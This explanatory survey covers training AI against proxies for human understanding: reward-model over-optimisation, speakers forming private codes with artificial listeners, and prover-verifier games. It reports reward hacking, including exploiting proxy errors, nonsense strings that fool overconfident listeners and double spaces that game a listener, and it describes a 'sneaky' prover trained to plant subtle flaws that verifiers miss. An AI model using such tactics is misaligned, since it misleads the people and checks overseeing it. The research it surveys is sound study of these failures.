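# Training AI on models of human understanding, and where those models differ from people

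## What it means to train against a model of human understanding

Developers often want readers to understand what an AI system writes, such as an explanation of a medical scan, a worked solution to a maths problem or a lesson. They can rarely afford to show every draft to people, measure what they understood and adjust the system accordingly, so they train against a proxy, which is a model or formula that estimates how readers would respond to a text. The human outcome that the proxy should track is the target, and the AI model being trained is the policy. The best-known proxy is the reward model, which developers fit to people's judgments of earlier outputs and then use to score new ones, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Other proxies include readability formulas, small models that check solutions, and simulated students.

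People can't easily score every output during training because it would take too long and cost too much. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write hints that help readers tell human prose from AI prose. They needed four months to collect 21,263 judgments from volunteers, or 3.9 for each pairing of a text with a hint. During training, the model then wrote eight new hints for each of about 1,130 texts. At the volunteers' pace, judging one pass of those hints as thoroughly would have taken more than six months, and by then the model would have been writing different ones. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, spent $4,000 on a study in which 126 people made 4,388 attempts at questions, or about 90 cents an attempt. At that rate, the million scores needed for a training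 run of 5,000 steps with 200 texts in each would cost about $900,000.

### The loop and its notation

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes outputs with higher scores more likely. The policy receives an item and writes several texts about it, and the proxy scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make texts like those that scored above the group's average more likely, and texts like the rest less likely. This cycle repeats for thousands of steps. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that draws n texts from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Both methods favor texts that the proxy scores highly, but the arithmetic is easier to follow for best-of-n.

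A little notation, adapted from Shu and colleagues, covers all of this. Let x be the item, e the text that the policy writes about it, a what a person does after seeing both, and y the correct response. Then P(a | x, e) is the share of people in the intended audience who would respond with a, and S(a | x, e) is the proxy's estimate of that share. The target is the expected rate of human success:

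J = average of P(a = y | x, e), over items x and the texts e that the policy writes.

Nobody can compute P for a text that no person has read, so the developer maximises the same quantity under S, minus a penalty:

Ĵ = average of S(a = y | x, e) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the texts that the policy now writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each text has become since training began. Developers include the penalty because they usually fit a proxy to texts much like those of the starting model, and have little reason to trust it on other texts. The standard form is a score minus a penalty for distance, though projects vary it. Shu and colleagues, for example, use the logarithm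 of S and also penalize length.

### Approval, felt clarity and comprehension

The notation does not specify what kind of response a is, and the choice matters because each kind records something different. A thumbs-up records approval, meaning that a person judged an output good, clear or correct, whether or not it is. A rating of how easy the text was to follow records felt clarity. An answer to a question about the text, or a decision made with its help, records comprehension.

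University students can misjudge how much they have learned. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* reports an experiment that randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses either to active instruction or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors, with identical content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but reported learning less. The paper attributes this to the effort of active work, which students at first read as a sign that they are learning badly. It warns that a superstar lecturer could leave students with such a strong feeling of learning that they would choose the lectures. An AI tutor trained on those students' reports would drift towards smooth lecturing for the same reason. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a later crossover trial, however, students felt that they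 learned more in the active sessions, possibly because people that far into their education are better judges of their own learning.

Similar gaps appear in text written by AI. Balepur and colleagues showed people two step-by-step plans for answering a maths or trivia question, asked which would help more, and then gave them one of the two at random. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. Six reward models did about as badly, at 51% to 60%. People also succeeded about equally often with the plan they had preferred as with the other one, so the result can't be explained by different plans suiting different people.

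People's sense that an explanation is clear is also a poor guide to whether they understand it. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations raised users' confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Participants in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) were as satisfied with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content, as with explanations they could act on, although they performed much better with the actionable ones.

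Simplifying a text can sometimes make it both easier to read and better understood. For *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original or simplified texts on subjects such as law and biology. Readers of the simplified versions answered 3.9 percentage points more questions correctly and rated the reading a third of a point easier on a five-point scale. The researchers had to measure both ease and comprehension to know that both had improved.

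### Selection on noise

Even a proxy fitted to the right kind of response makes mistakes, the simplest of which are random. Suppose the policy writes 100 explanations of one item, and their true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy's score for each is the true quality plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score is about 3.5.

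Suppose a model of human understanding scores 100 explanations, and each score is the explanation's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score averages about 3.5, but the true quality of that explanation averages only about 1.8, because quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the expected share of a proxy score due to true quality equals the variance of true quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the standard deviation of the error doubles to 2, the highest score rises to about 5.6 while the true quality of that explanation falls to about 1.1. A proxy with no error would have selected an explanation with a true quality of about 2.5.

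This kind of noise inflates scores, but it doesn't make selecting from more candidates harmful. With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, the winner scores about 5.4 and has a true quality of about 2.7, so the extra search still helps. Gao and colleagues point out that if such noise were the only problem, true quality would keep rising with the proxy score. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so either the noise was of a more harmful kind or something else caused the fall.

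### Systematic error

Errors tied to a recognisable feature of the text are more likely to cause problems than random ones. A proxy may already have the background knowledge that an explanation leaves out, and so give a top score to an explanation that a human reader couldn't follow. It may also fail to penalise symbols so dense that they would exhaust a person. The policy can produce more of such a feature in every text, whereas a random error on one text doesn't help it with the next. Training therefore pushes the policy towards texts on which the proxy and people disagree.

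Length is the classic example of a proxy for quality. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) trained a policy on a reward that only counted words, and used a much larger reward model to judge true quality. The quality score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, so length was a serviceable proxy at first. After that, the quality score fell steadily while the word count kept climbing.

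High average accuracy does not protect against this. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) study policies that train inside a learned simulator of the world. They note that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at a single point, which the policy can learn to visit repeatedly. They argue that a simulator should be judged by its worst error over the policies that might train in it, rather than by its average error on recorded data.

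The penalty for moving far from the starting model helps with some systematic errors and does nothing for others. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) explains that, in the idealised case, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each text's probability under the starting model by an exponential of its score. The rarer a text is at the start, the higher the score it needs to become common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example. When the proxy overrated rare bad outputs, true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 as the penalty weakened, then dropped to 0.40, so a moderately heavy penalty would have kept most of the gain. When the proxy overrated an output that was already common, true reward fell from the start. No penalty strength made training worthwhile in that case, because even a small move away from the starting model exploited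 the error.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy score still means a better human outcome. Researchers had often run into it before 2022, but human labels were too expensive for them to measure it carefully. Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked how the large model's scores for those policies changed.

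"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that the true score rose and then fell along a regular curve. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, the true score follows d(α − βd) under best-of-n and d(α − β log d) under RL. The coefficient α measures the early gain, and β measures how quickly it erodes. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). The best-of-n curve, fitted on up to 1,000 candidates, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. The KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and gave no better true score at a given distance, though the researchers cautioned that this could depend on their settings.

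*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL curve also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) lists the main remedies that reduce the damage: combining several reward models, averaging their weights, and imposing constraints. It also cites a proof that a different penalty, the χ² divergence, gives guarantees that KL cannot. Combining models is less reliable when they share their pretraining, because *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes that such models make correlated errors and so can all agree and still be wrong. Collecting fresh human labels during training and refitting the reward model also helps, though the gains shrink from round to round.

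*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a more precise answer to how far to push. It shows that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL distance or of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the proxy, whichever is smaller. Once the distance exceeds that logarithm, moving further adds risk and no benefit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. The paper's experiments, which again used a large model in place of people, fit the law closely. It describes reward optimisation as very like choosing among normally distributed candidates using noisy feedback, much as in the example of the 100 explanations.

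Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, did use human ratings. They show that a proxy's average correlation with people does not determine how much people gain from optimising it, because the gain depends on the high-scoring items, while the correlation averages over all items. A few hundred items, each rated by several people, were enough to forecast the gain, but only for very gentle optimisation, at distances up to 0.10. By the formula that Gao and colleagues use, picking the better of two candidates is already a distance of 0.19, and picking the best of 100 is a distance of 3.6.

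Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some errors in a proxy reward are harmless and some speed up training. If the proxy scores a text below the policy's current average, the text generally gains no probability, so its exact score hardly matters. An error on a very rare text is also harmless for a while, but the longer the training, the rarer the text has to be. An error can help when, for example, one excellent output is worth 1, a decent one is worth 0.8, and others are worth −1. If the decent output starts out far more common than the excellent one, training on accurate rewards moves nearly all the probability onto the decent output and can then stall there almost indefinitely. A proxy that wrongly scores the decent output at −1 sends the policy straight to the excellent one.

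So nobody can grade a proxy without knowing which policy will train against it. Shang and colleagues tried to apply this by training four language models against 13 reward models. Accuracy measures that didn't count the harmless errors usually predicted the results better than the standard measure. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so these measures are a weak basis for choosing a reward model.

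Nearly all of these measurements share a limitation that Gao and colleagues noted in their own work. When a model stands in for the human judge, the experiment cannot detect cases in which real judges pick an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. The curves show how a proxy's scores diverge from a judge's verdicts, not whether those verdicts reflect comprehension. The value of a gain against a proxy therefore depends on what the developers fitted the proxy to, which could be approvals, clarity ratings, answers to questions, or no human data at all. It also depends on whether they then optimised a policy against the proxy, since a proxy that ranks ordinary texts well can fail on texts selected because it scored them highly. Finally, it depends on whether they tested people afterwards, and whether those people had to answer questions and make decisions or only say that they liked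 what they read.

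## Speakers trained on an artificial listener

A reference game is the simplest way to compare an artificial reader with a human one. A speaker model sees a few images, one of them marked, and writes a caption. A listener model sees the same images without the mark, reads the caption and picks an image. Both models receive a reward if it picks the marked image and a penalty otherwise. The speaker is the policy, and the listener is the proxy for a human reader. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) traces the game to David Lewis's 1969 work. To measure how far the proxy differs from people, researchers give people the same captions and count how often they pick the marked image.

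In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) played the game with pairs of similar cartoon scenes. Each scene had about six human-written captions. When a human speaker sent one at random, a human listener picked the right scene 81% of the time. When the speaker chose the caption that best distinguished the two scenes, success rose to 97%, so a model that already wrote good captions could still gain a lot by learning which to send.

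The researchers trained several speakers, each together with its own listener. One speaker began with 100 arbitrary symbols and no English. Others began as captioning models. The researchers used the rewards either to update the captioner itself or to train a separate reranker, which chose among 20 captions from an unchanged captioner. The last column of the table shows the listener's success rate minus people's, in percentage points.

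| How the speaker learned | Its own listener | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only, no English | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| Captioning only, no rewards | 77% | 78% | −1 |
| Captioner tuned on rewards, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% | 20 |
| Captioner tuned on rewards, KL penalty | 79% | 69% | 10 |
| Captioning and rewards together, low weight on captioning | 94% | 71% | 23 |
| Captioning and rewards together, equal weights | 90% | 69% | 21 |
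| Reranker that scores captions directly | 92% | 81% | 11 |
| Same reranker, also favoring likely captions | 91% | 78% | 13 |
| Reranker with its own model of the listener | 83% | 86% | −3 |

The captioner that never played the game scored 78% with people. Every speaker whose captioner was trained with rewards scored lower than that with people, and higher with its own listener. Only the reranker with its own model of the listener beat the first captioner by a statistically significant margin.

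### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished three ways a speaker's language can drift from human language. Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency, as when the captioner tuned without a KL penalty produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. A reranker, for example, came to use "tree" for the ground and sent "the tent is in the tree". Pragmatic drift occurs when the speaker relies on an interpretation that differs from the one a person would give.

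A language model can detect structural drift by computing how probable the caption is as English, and a captioning model can detect semantic drift by computing how probable the caption is given the image. Neither calculation detects pragmatic drift, because a caption with pragmatic drift can still be fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore used the gap in the table as a rough measure of pragmatic drift. The gap measures pragmatic drift alone only if the other two kinds are absent, which is clearly not the case for the speaker with no English.

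To rule out the other two kinds, the researchers restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the marked image, so it could choose only among fluent, true sentences. In one test it sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both images, so a person could only have guessed, but the listener picked the right one. The researchers suggest that the two models had come to use the sentence to mean something more, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the image was darker.

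Such a code is easy to build. Suppose "Mike has a hat" and "Mike is sitting" are both true of both scenes. The speaker can send the hat caption when the marked scene is the darker one and the sitting caption when it is the lighter one. A listener that learns this rule always picks the right scene, while a person with perfect English has to guess and is right half the time.

The gap between the artificial listener's success rate and people's grew when more of the speaker and listener models could change. When only the speaker's choice of caption could adapt, the listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When both models could also change how they processed images, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. Checking the captions for grammar and accuracy would not have revealed a problem.

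### Listeners that learn and listeners that don't

A private code of this kind depends on co-adaptation, in which the speaker and listener adjust to each other. A frozen listener, whose parameters stay fixed while the speaker trains, can't learn a new code. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human-written captions that distinguished the two scenes, froze it, and retrained four of their speakers against it. The success rate with human listeners rose from 69% to 75% for the captioner tuned with a KL penalty, from 81% to 86% for the direct reranker, and from 86% to 87% for the reranker with a model of the listener. It fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker that learned captioning and the game together. With about 400 human picks per speaker, the test could barely detect changes of this size.

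Freezing the listener helped somewhat, but two of the four speakers still did worse with people than the captioner trained without a reward. Restricting the speaker to choosing among ordinary captions made more difference than freezing the listener.

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that a fixed listener largely prevents drift by tying the language to the listener's original training data, but that a speaker can still learn to exploit statistical oddities in the listener's behavior. Joint training can therefore create new errors in the listener, whereas training against a fixed listener can only find existing errors, though there may be a great many of them.

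### Overconfident listeners and ensembles

*Calibrate your listeners!* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) showed that a speaker can succeed with the listener it was trained on and do little better than chance with others. Speakers had to identify one of three images of colored shapes for a frozen listener. When a speaker could use only the 15 words and symbols found in the shape descriptions, it succeeded on 90% of new games with its training listener and 80% with listeners it had never met. When the speaker and listener instead had a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words, success was 94% with the training listener but 36% with new listeners, where guessing would give 33%. Only 1% of the speaker's tokens related to the shapes.

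This happened because the listener was poorly calibrated, meaning its confidence did not match its chance of being right. An ideal listener would assign equal probability to the three images when given nonsense. The trained listener assigned nearly all the probability to one image, because its training had not taught it to be uncertain about unfamiliar strings. The speaker only had to find nonsense that happened to make the listener confident in the right image.

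Wang and colleagues replaced the single listener with an ensemble of up to 30 listeners, trained separately from different random starting points and on different portions of the data. The speaker's loss was the negative logarithm of the average probability that the listeners gave to the marked image. Suppose a nonsense string leads a single listener to give the marked image a probability of 0.98. The loss is then 0.02, which is nearly perfect. If 30 listeners are equally confident but split evenly among the three images, the average is about a third and the loss is 1.1. A description that they all learned to read, such as "red circle", therefore has a much lower loss than the nonsense.

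As the ensemble grew, the gap between the speaker's success with training listeners and with new listeners closed. With 30 listeners, 48% of the speaker's tokens came from the vocabulary of the shapes, up from 1%. Running a single listener many times with random parts switched off took less compute than an ensemble, but it improved neither the listener's calibration nor the speaker's success with new listeners.

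Wang and colleagues tested their speaker on new artificial listeners, but not on people. The new listeners had the same design as the training listeners and learned from the same kind of data. Like reward models with shared pretraining, they probably made many of the same errors. About half the speaker's tokens were still unrelated to shapes, and its relevant words were often repetitive. Others have since tried training models that write solutions against several readers at once.

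### Information that people lack

A speaker can also learn to rely on something that the listener perceives correctly but a person doesn't perceive. In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) trained speakers with two frozen listeners. The speakers' reward was the first listener's success minus the second's. The listeners were copies of the same model, but the second saw altered images.

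When the second listener saw pictures of clothing in grayscale, the speaker stopped naming garments and used only colors. "The yellow jacket with a black hood" became "yellow". The share of captions with a color word rose from 56% to 100%, and the share that named the right garment fell from 44% to zero. When the second listener saw blurred images, which preserved colors but not shapes, the speaker named garments and used fewer color words. When the second listener saw only the top-right corner, the speaker described objects elsewhere in the image. The speaker learned all of this from rewards alone, without any examples of what to write.

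This experiment did not involve people either, and it explicitly rewarded the speaker when one listener failed, which ordinary training does not do. But ordinary training doesn't penalize captions that people can't use, so a speaker may still come to rely on details that only the artificial listener can see.

Such details can exist before any training on the game. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) tested an existing captioning model and an existing image-retrieval model on sets of ten nearly identical video frames. The retrieval model found the right frame 27.9% of the time from the machine's captions and 17.4% of the time from captions written by people, although the people had seen the other frames and the captioner had not.

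The researchers then gave people a selection of these sets on which the retrieval model was right exactly half the time. People found the right frame 54.3% of the time from human captions but only 12.8% of the time from the machine's captions, when guessing would have given 10%. The researchers could not explain how the retrieval model used such vague captions. An obvious possible explanation is that both models relied on the same image-processing network, CLIP. The study tested only that one pair of models.

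### The same measurement with newer models

The speakers of 2020 were small networks that had learned English from captions of cartoons, so the size of their gap is weak evidence about current models, which start with much better English. The game also leaves out much of what makes explanations hard. It has one right answer, the caption is short, and nobody needs background knowledge to use it. The game can show whether a person identifies the right image, but not whether someone would form a false belief from a longer text.

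Newer models still form conventions with each other more easily than with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs described ten abstract figures to each other over five rounds, with no training in between. Accuracy rose from 56% to 99% for pairs of GPT-5 models and from 81% to 93% for pairs of people, but only from 54% to about 70% for mixed pairs. Instructing GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions made its messages as short as people's, but mixed pairs still did much worse than the other pairs.

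In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 describe baskets to a listener over four rounds. When the listener was a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round. When the listener was another copy of GPT-5.2, accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so people's failure to understand its language does not fully explain the decline.

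Other researchers have trained newer speakers on listeners that stay fixed during training, then tested the speakers with people. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) found that captions tuned for an image-retrieval model helped people more than the original captions did, on a collection of web images whose original captions were poor. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 to prefer the shortest caption from which a listener trained on human captions could identify the image. In games with people about photographs, its messages became 41% shorter from the first round to the last, while success rose by about 15%. A version trained on success alone was more accurate with people, but its messages were much longer and did not shrink.

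The closest modern repeat of the 2020 measurement is Wright and Suhr's *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026). They trained Molmo, a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, to describe an object in a photograph, using two frozen listeners. One was another copy of Molmo, which pointed to the object described. The other was a version they had trained on recordings of people's eye movements to predict where a person would look after each word. They tested the speakers with Qwen, a separate model, and with people, who heard the description read aloud and clicked on the image.

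| Training listener and reward | Qwen | People | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.7% | 75.2% | 15.4 |
| Molmo, final point correct | 61.9% | 86.0% | 18.1 |
| Molmo, any point correct | 58.0% | 85.0% | 24.4 |
| Molmo, progress after each word | 52.1% | 73.9% | 4.4 |
| Molmo, words up to first correct point | 46.2% | 66.8% | 2.0 |
| Gaze, final point correct | 54.3% | 77.7% | 11.0 |
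| Gaze, any point correct | 51.8% | 80.0% | 9.5 |
| Gaze, progress after each word | 51.4% | 75.5% | 4.0 |
| Gaze, words up to first correct point | 54.2% | 73.3% | 4.2 |
| People's own descriptions | 89.0% | 92.5% | 3.4 |

Qwen had a stricter task than people, so the changes within each column are more informative than the difference between columns. All eight kinds of training improved success with Qwen, at least slightly. Five improved it with people and three lowered it, though two of those drops were under two points. The plain reward for a correct final answer raised people's success the most, by nearly 11 points, but it also made the descriptions longer. Compared with the results of 2020, this is good evidence that a capable speaker can learn something people can use by training with a frozen listener.

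Rewarding each word was riskier. The speaker that Molmo rewarded for progress put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of words. Wright and Suhr suspect that the empty tokens gave the listener extra chances to find the object. The spaces also garbled the speech that people heard, which may partly explain the lower human score. Another speaker occasionally sent bare coordinates, which Molmo can read but people can't. Without the KL penalty, one gaze-trained speaker's reward rose late in training while its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens.

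When the speaker was trained with a reward for progress from the listener trained on eye movements, its descriptions shrank from fifteen words to four. People did as well as they had before the training, and found the object about three seconds sooner. The benefits were less consistent for two other speaker models, perhaps because the researchers kept the settings they had chosen for Molmo.

A small amount of human writing was a strong alternative to training on a listener. Fine-tuning Molmo on about 88 human-written descriptions, 1% of a set of 8,800, raised its success with Qwen to 60.3%, with an average of 3.3 words. That nearly matched the best speaker trained on a listener, which used almost 20 words in the same test. Wright and Suhr did not test the fine-tuned version with people.

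## Solutions written for a smaller model to check

Someone reading a worked solution has to decide whether it is right, whereas the listener in a reference game only has to pick an image. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that a much smaller model could check, and then had people check the solutions too. The researchers wanted the solutions to be legible, meaning that a reader can follow them and tell whether they are correct.

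The large model is the prover and the small one is the verifier. Both terms come from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before accepting. Two conditions define success. Completeness requires the prover's solutions to be correct and the verifier to accept them. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to get wrong solutions accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that idealised players reach an equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold, but their proof doesn't cover human readers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that research on verification mostly treats it as a training device or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

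### The game, round by round

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the prover had used about a thousand times as much computing power in pretraining as the verifier. The researchers knew the right answer to every problem, and they split the problems in two so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same ones.

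Each round begins by training the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, on a set where half the solutions are correct. In the first round, these solutions come from the untrained prover. Later rounds also include solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.

The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains against it with RL. For each problem, a prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. In both roles the prover should write a solution that the verifier scores highly, but the solution should be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt contains an instruction to include a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid.

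Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward is then:

- v, if v is positive and the answer suits the role;
- −v, if v is positive and the answer doesn't suit the role;
- −1, if v is zero or negative.

The helpful prover therefore loses 0.3 for a wrong solution that scores 0.3 above average, and 1 for a correct solution that scores below average. This reward puts being convincing ahead of being right. The researchers also tried the opposite order, but it worked less well. Under that order, the helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, so the verifier could probably tell them apart by style and learn little about the maths. When being convincing came first, a small classifier could tell the two kinds of solution apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did little better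 than chance in the last.

The sneaky role also makes a private code much less useful. In the game that Lazaridou and colleagues studied, the speaker and listener both gained from such a code. Here the same model plays both the helpful and sneaky roles, so if a phrasing comes to mark correct solutions, the sneaky prover can also use it, and the next verifier learns to ignore it.

The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. The researchers then reset both models, add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again. An example from OpenAI shows how the flaws changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover's solution was correct until the last line, which gave five times nine as 36. In round 3, its solution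 made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which gave 15 for her and 75 for her father. Every multiplication was correct, so a reader could find the mistake only by going back to the question.

The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. The researchers trained separate provers purely to attack it, and these needed more and more steps to succeed. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. With a thousandth of the compute, some attacks still worked until round 4.

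A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and the prover filled its solutions with announcements about "useful naming conventions". A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small model can't verify anything, and that a prover can too easily anticipate the mistakes of a model its own size. They could not rule out that badly chosen settings caused the failures.

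### What hurried people could check

Kirchner and colleagues gave three reasons for using a small model in place of people. First, models already help people judge outputs, and relying on them is easier to scale. Second, changing the verifier's size lets researchers study how the gap in ability affects legibility. Third, where human feedback is scarce, text that a weaker model can check may be somewhat easier for people to check as well. The small model resembles a person mainly in its situation, because it can't solve the problem itself and has to rely on the written solution, much like a person with under a minute and no scratch paper. These reasons don't imply that small models and people make the same mistakes, and the researchers found it surprising that legibility carried over to people.

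In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet, and they had to assess the whole solution, not just the final answer. Each saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from every version of the prover and got no feedback on whether their judgments were correct. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

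A comparison prover was trained on correctness alone. Its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. Raters took longer to check them and made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained prover. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

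With the helpful prover, raters became faster and more accurate from round to round, but these gains made up for an early decline. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The game therefore preserved the starting model's legibility. The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes, not deliberate ones.

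The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten raters had a minute for each solution. They caught a fairly high share of the flaws at first and fewer in later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain the decline, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. If the solutions themselves caused the decline, flaws that a small model misses are also hard for people to spot. That would support using the small model as a proxy for people, but it would also mean that the game produces a model good at misleading them.

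The same pilot included provers that had no roles and were trained only to raise the verifier's score. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to exploit, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. The test was small and flawed, so this is only weak evidence that making a verifier harder to exploit doesn't necessarily make solutions easier for people to check.

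### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model gives up to make its solutions checkable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that in the 2024 experiment, the prover trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained on correctness alone. OpenAI describes the game-trained prover's improvement as half the gain available from training on correctness alone.

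Kirchner and colleagues thought this might overstate how much clear writing hurts performance, because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Training it to write clearly therefore also limited how it could solve the problem. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to write clearly, and training a second to turn the solution into a readable justification.

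Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, on correctness alone and then froze it. A translator, trained from the same base model, takes the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

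The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and scored 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A single prover trained in the ordinary game scored only 22.3%, but that comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the two jobs. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may have been another main cause of its low score.

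Faithfulness in this system means only that the two answers match. The translation doesn't have to describe how the solver reached its answer. When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems, the faithful translator has to justify a wrong answer, but the reward penalises it when that justification is unusually convincing to the verifier. Kim and Lee left measuring legibility with people to future work, so it is unknown whether people would notice the errors. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the two rounds.

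### Readers that continue the reasoning

Another way to test whether a model can follow some reasoning is to have it take over partway through and finish. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) trained a strong model while a frozen weaker one took over at random points in each solution. The pair earned a reward only if they reached the right answer together. On grade-school maths, the strong model stopped using jargon and remained accurate.

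*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REMUL, which uses several listener models. A speaker model reasons its way to an answer, and the method cuts the reasoning off at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three listeners each continue the reasoning from all three points without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker's reward is the number of these nine continuations that end in its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The listeners were about the same size as the speaker, so the method tests whether different models, rather than weaker ones, can follow the reasoning.

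Training on this reward alone lowered the accuracy of one speaker, Qwen3-14B, by an average of 3.2 percentage points on four sets of reasoning problems. Adding a reward for correct answers did not solve the problem, because the two rewards interfered with each other. REMUL instead trains the model for agreement first and then fine-tunes it on the final answers only. Its accuracy ended 1.8 points above the starting level, and it became 2.5 points more likely to acknowledge a hint that had changed its answer.

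The speaker could cheat by stating the answer early, so that every listener repeats it. This does not seem to have happened much, since the trained speaker on average needed more of its reasoning before it could answer correctly. Using varied listeners helped, as it did with the listener ensembles in reference games. Using three copies of the speaker's own model as listeners produced smaller gains in acknowledging hints, and using a single listener drawn at random removed most of the benefit.

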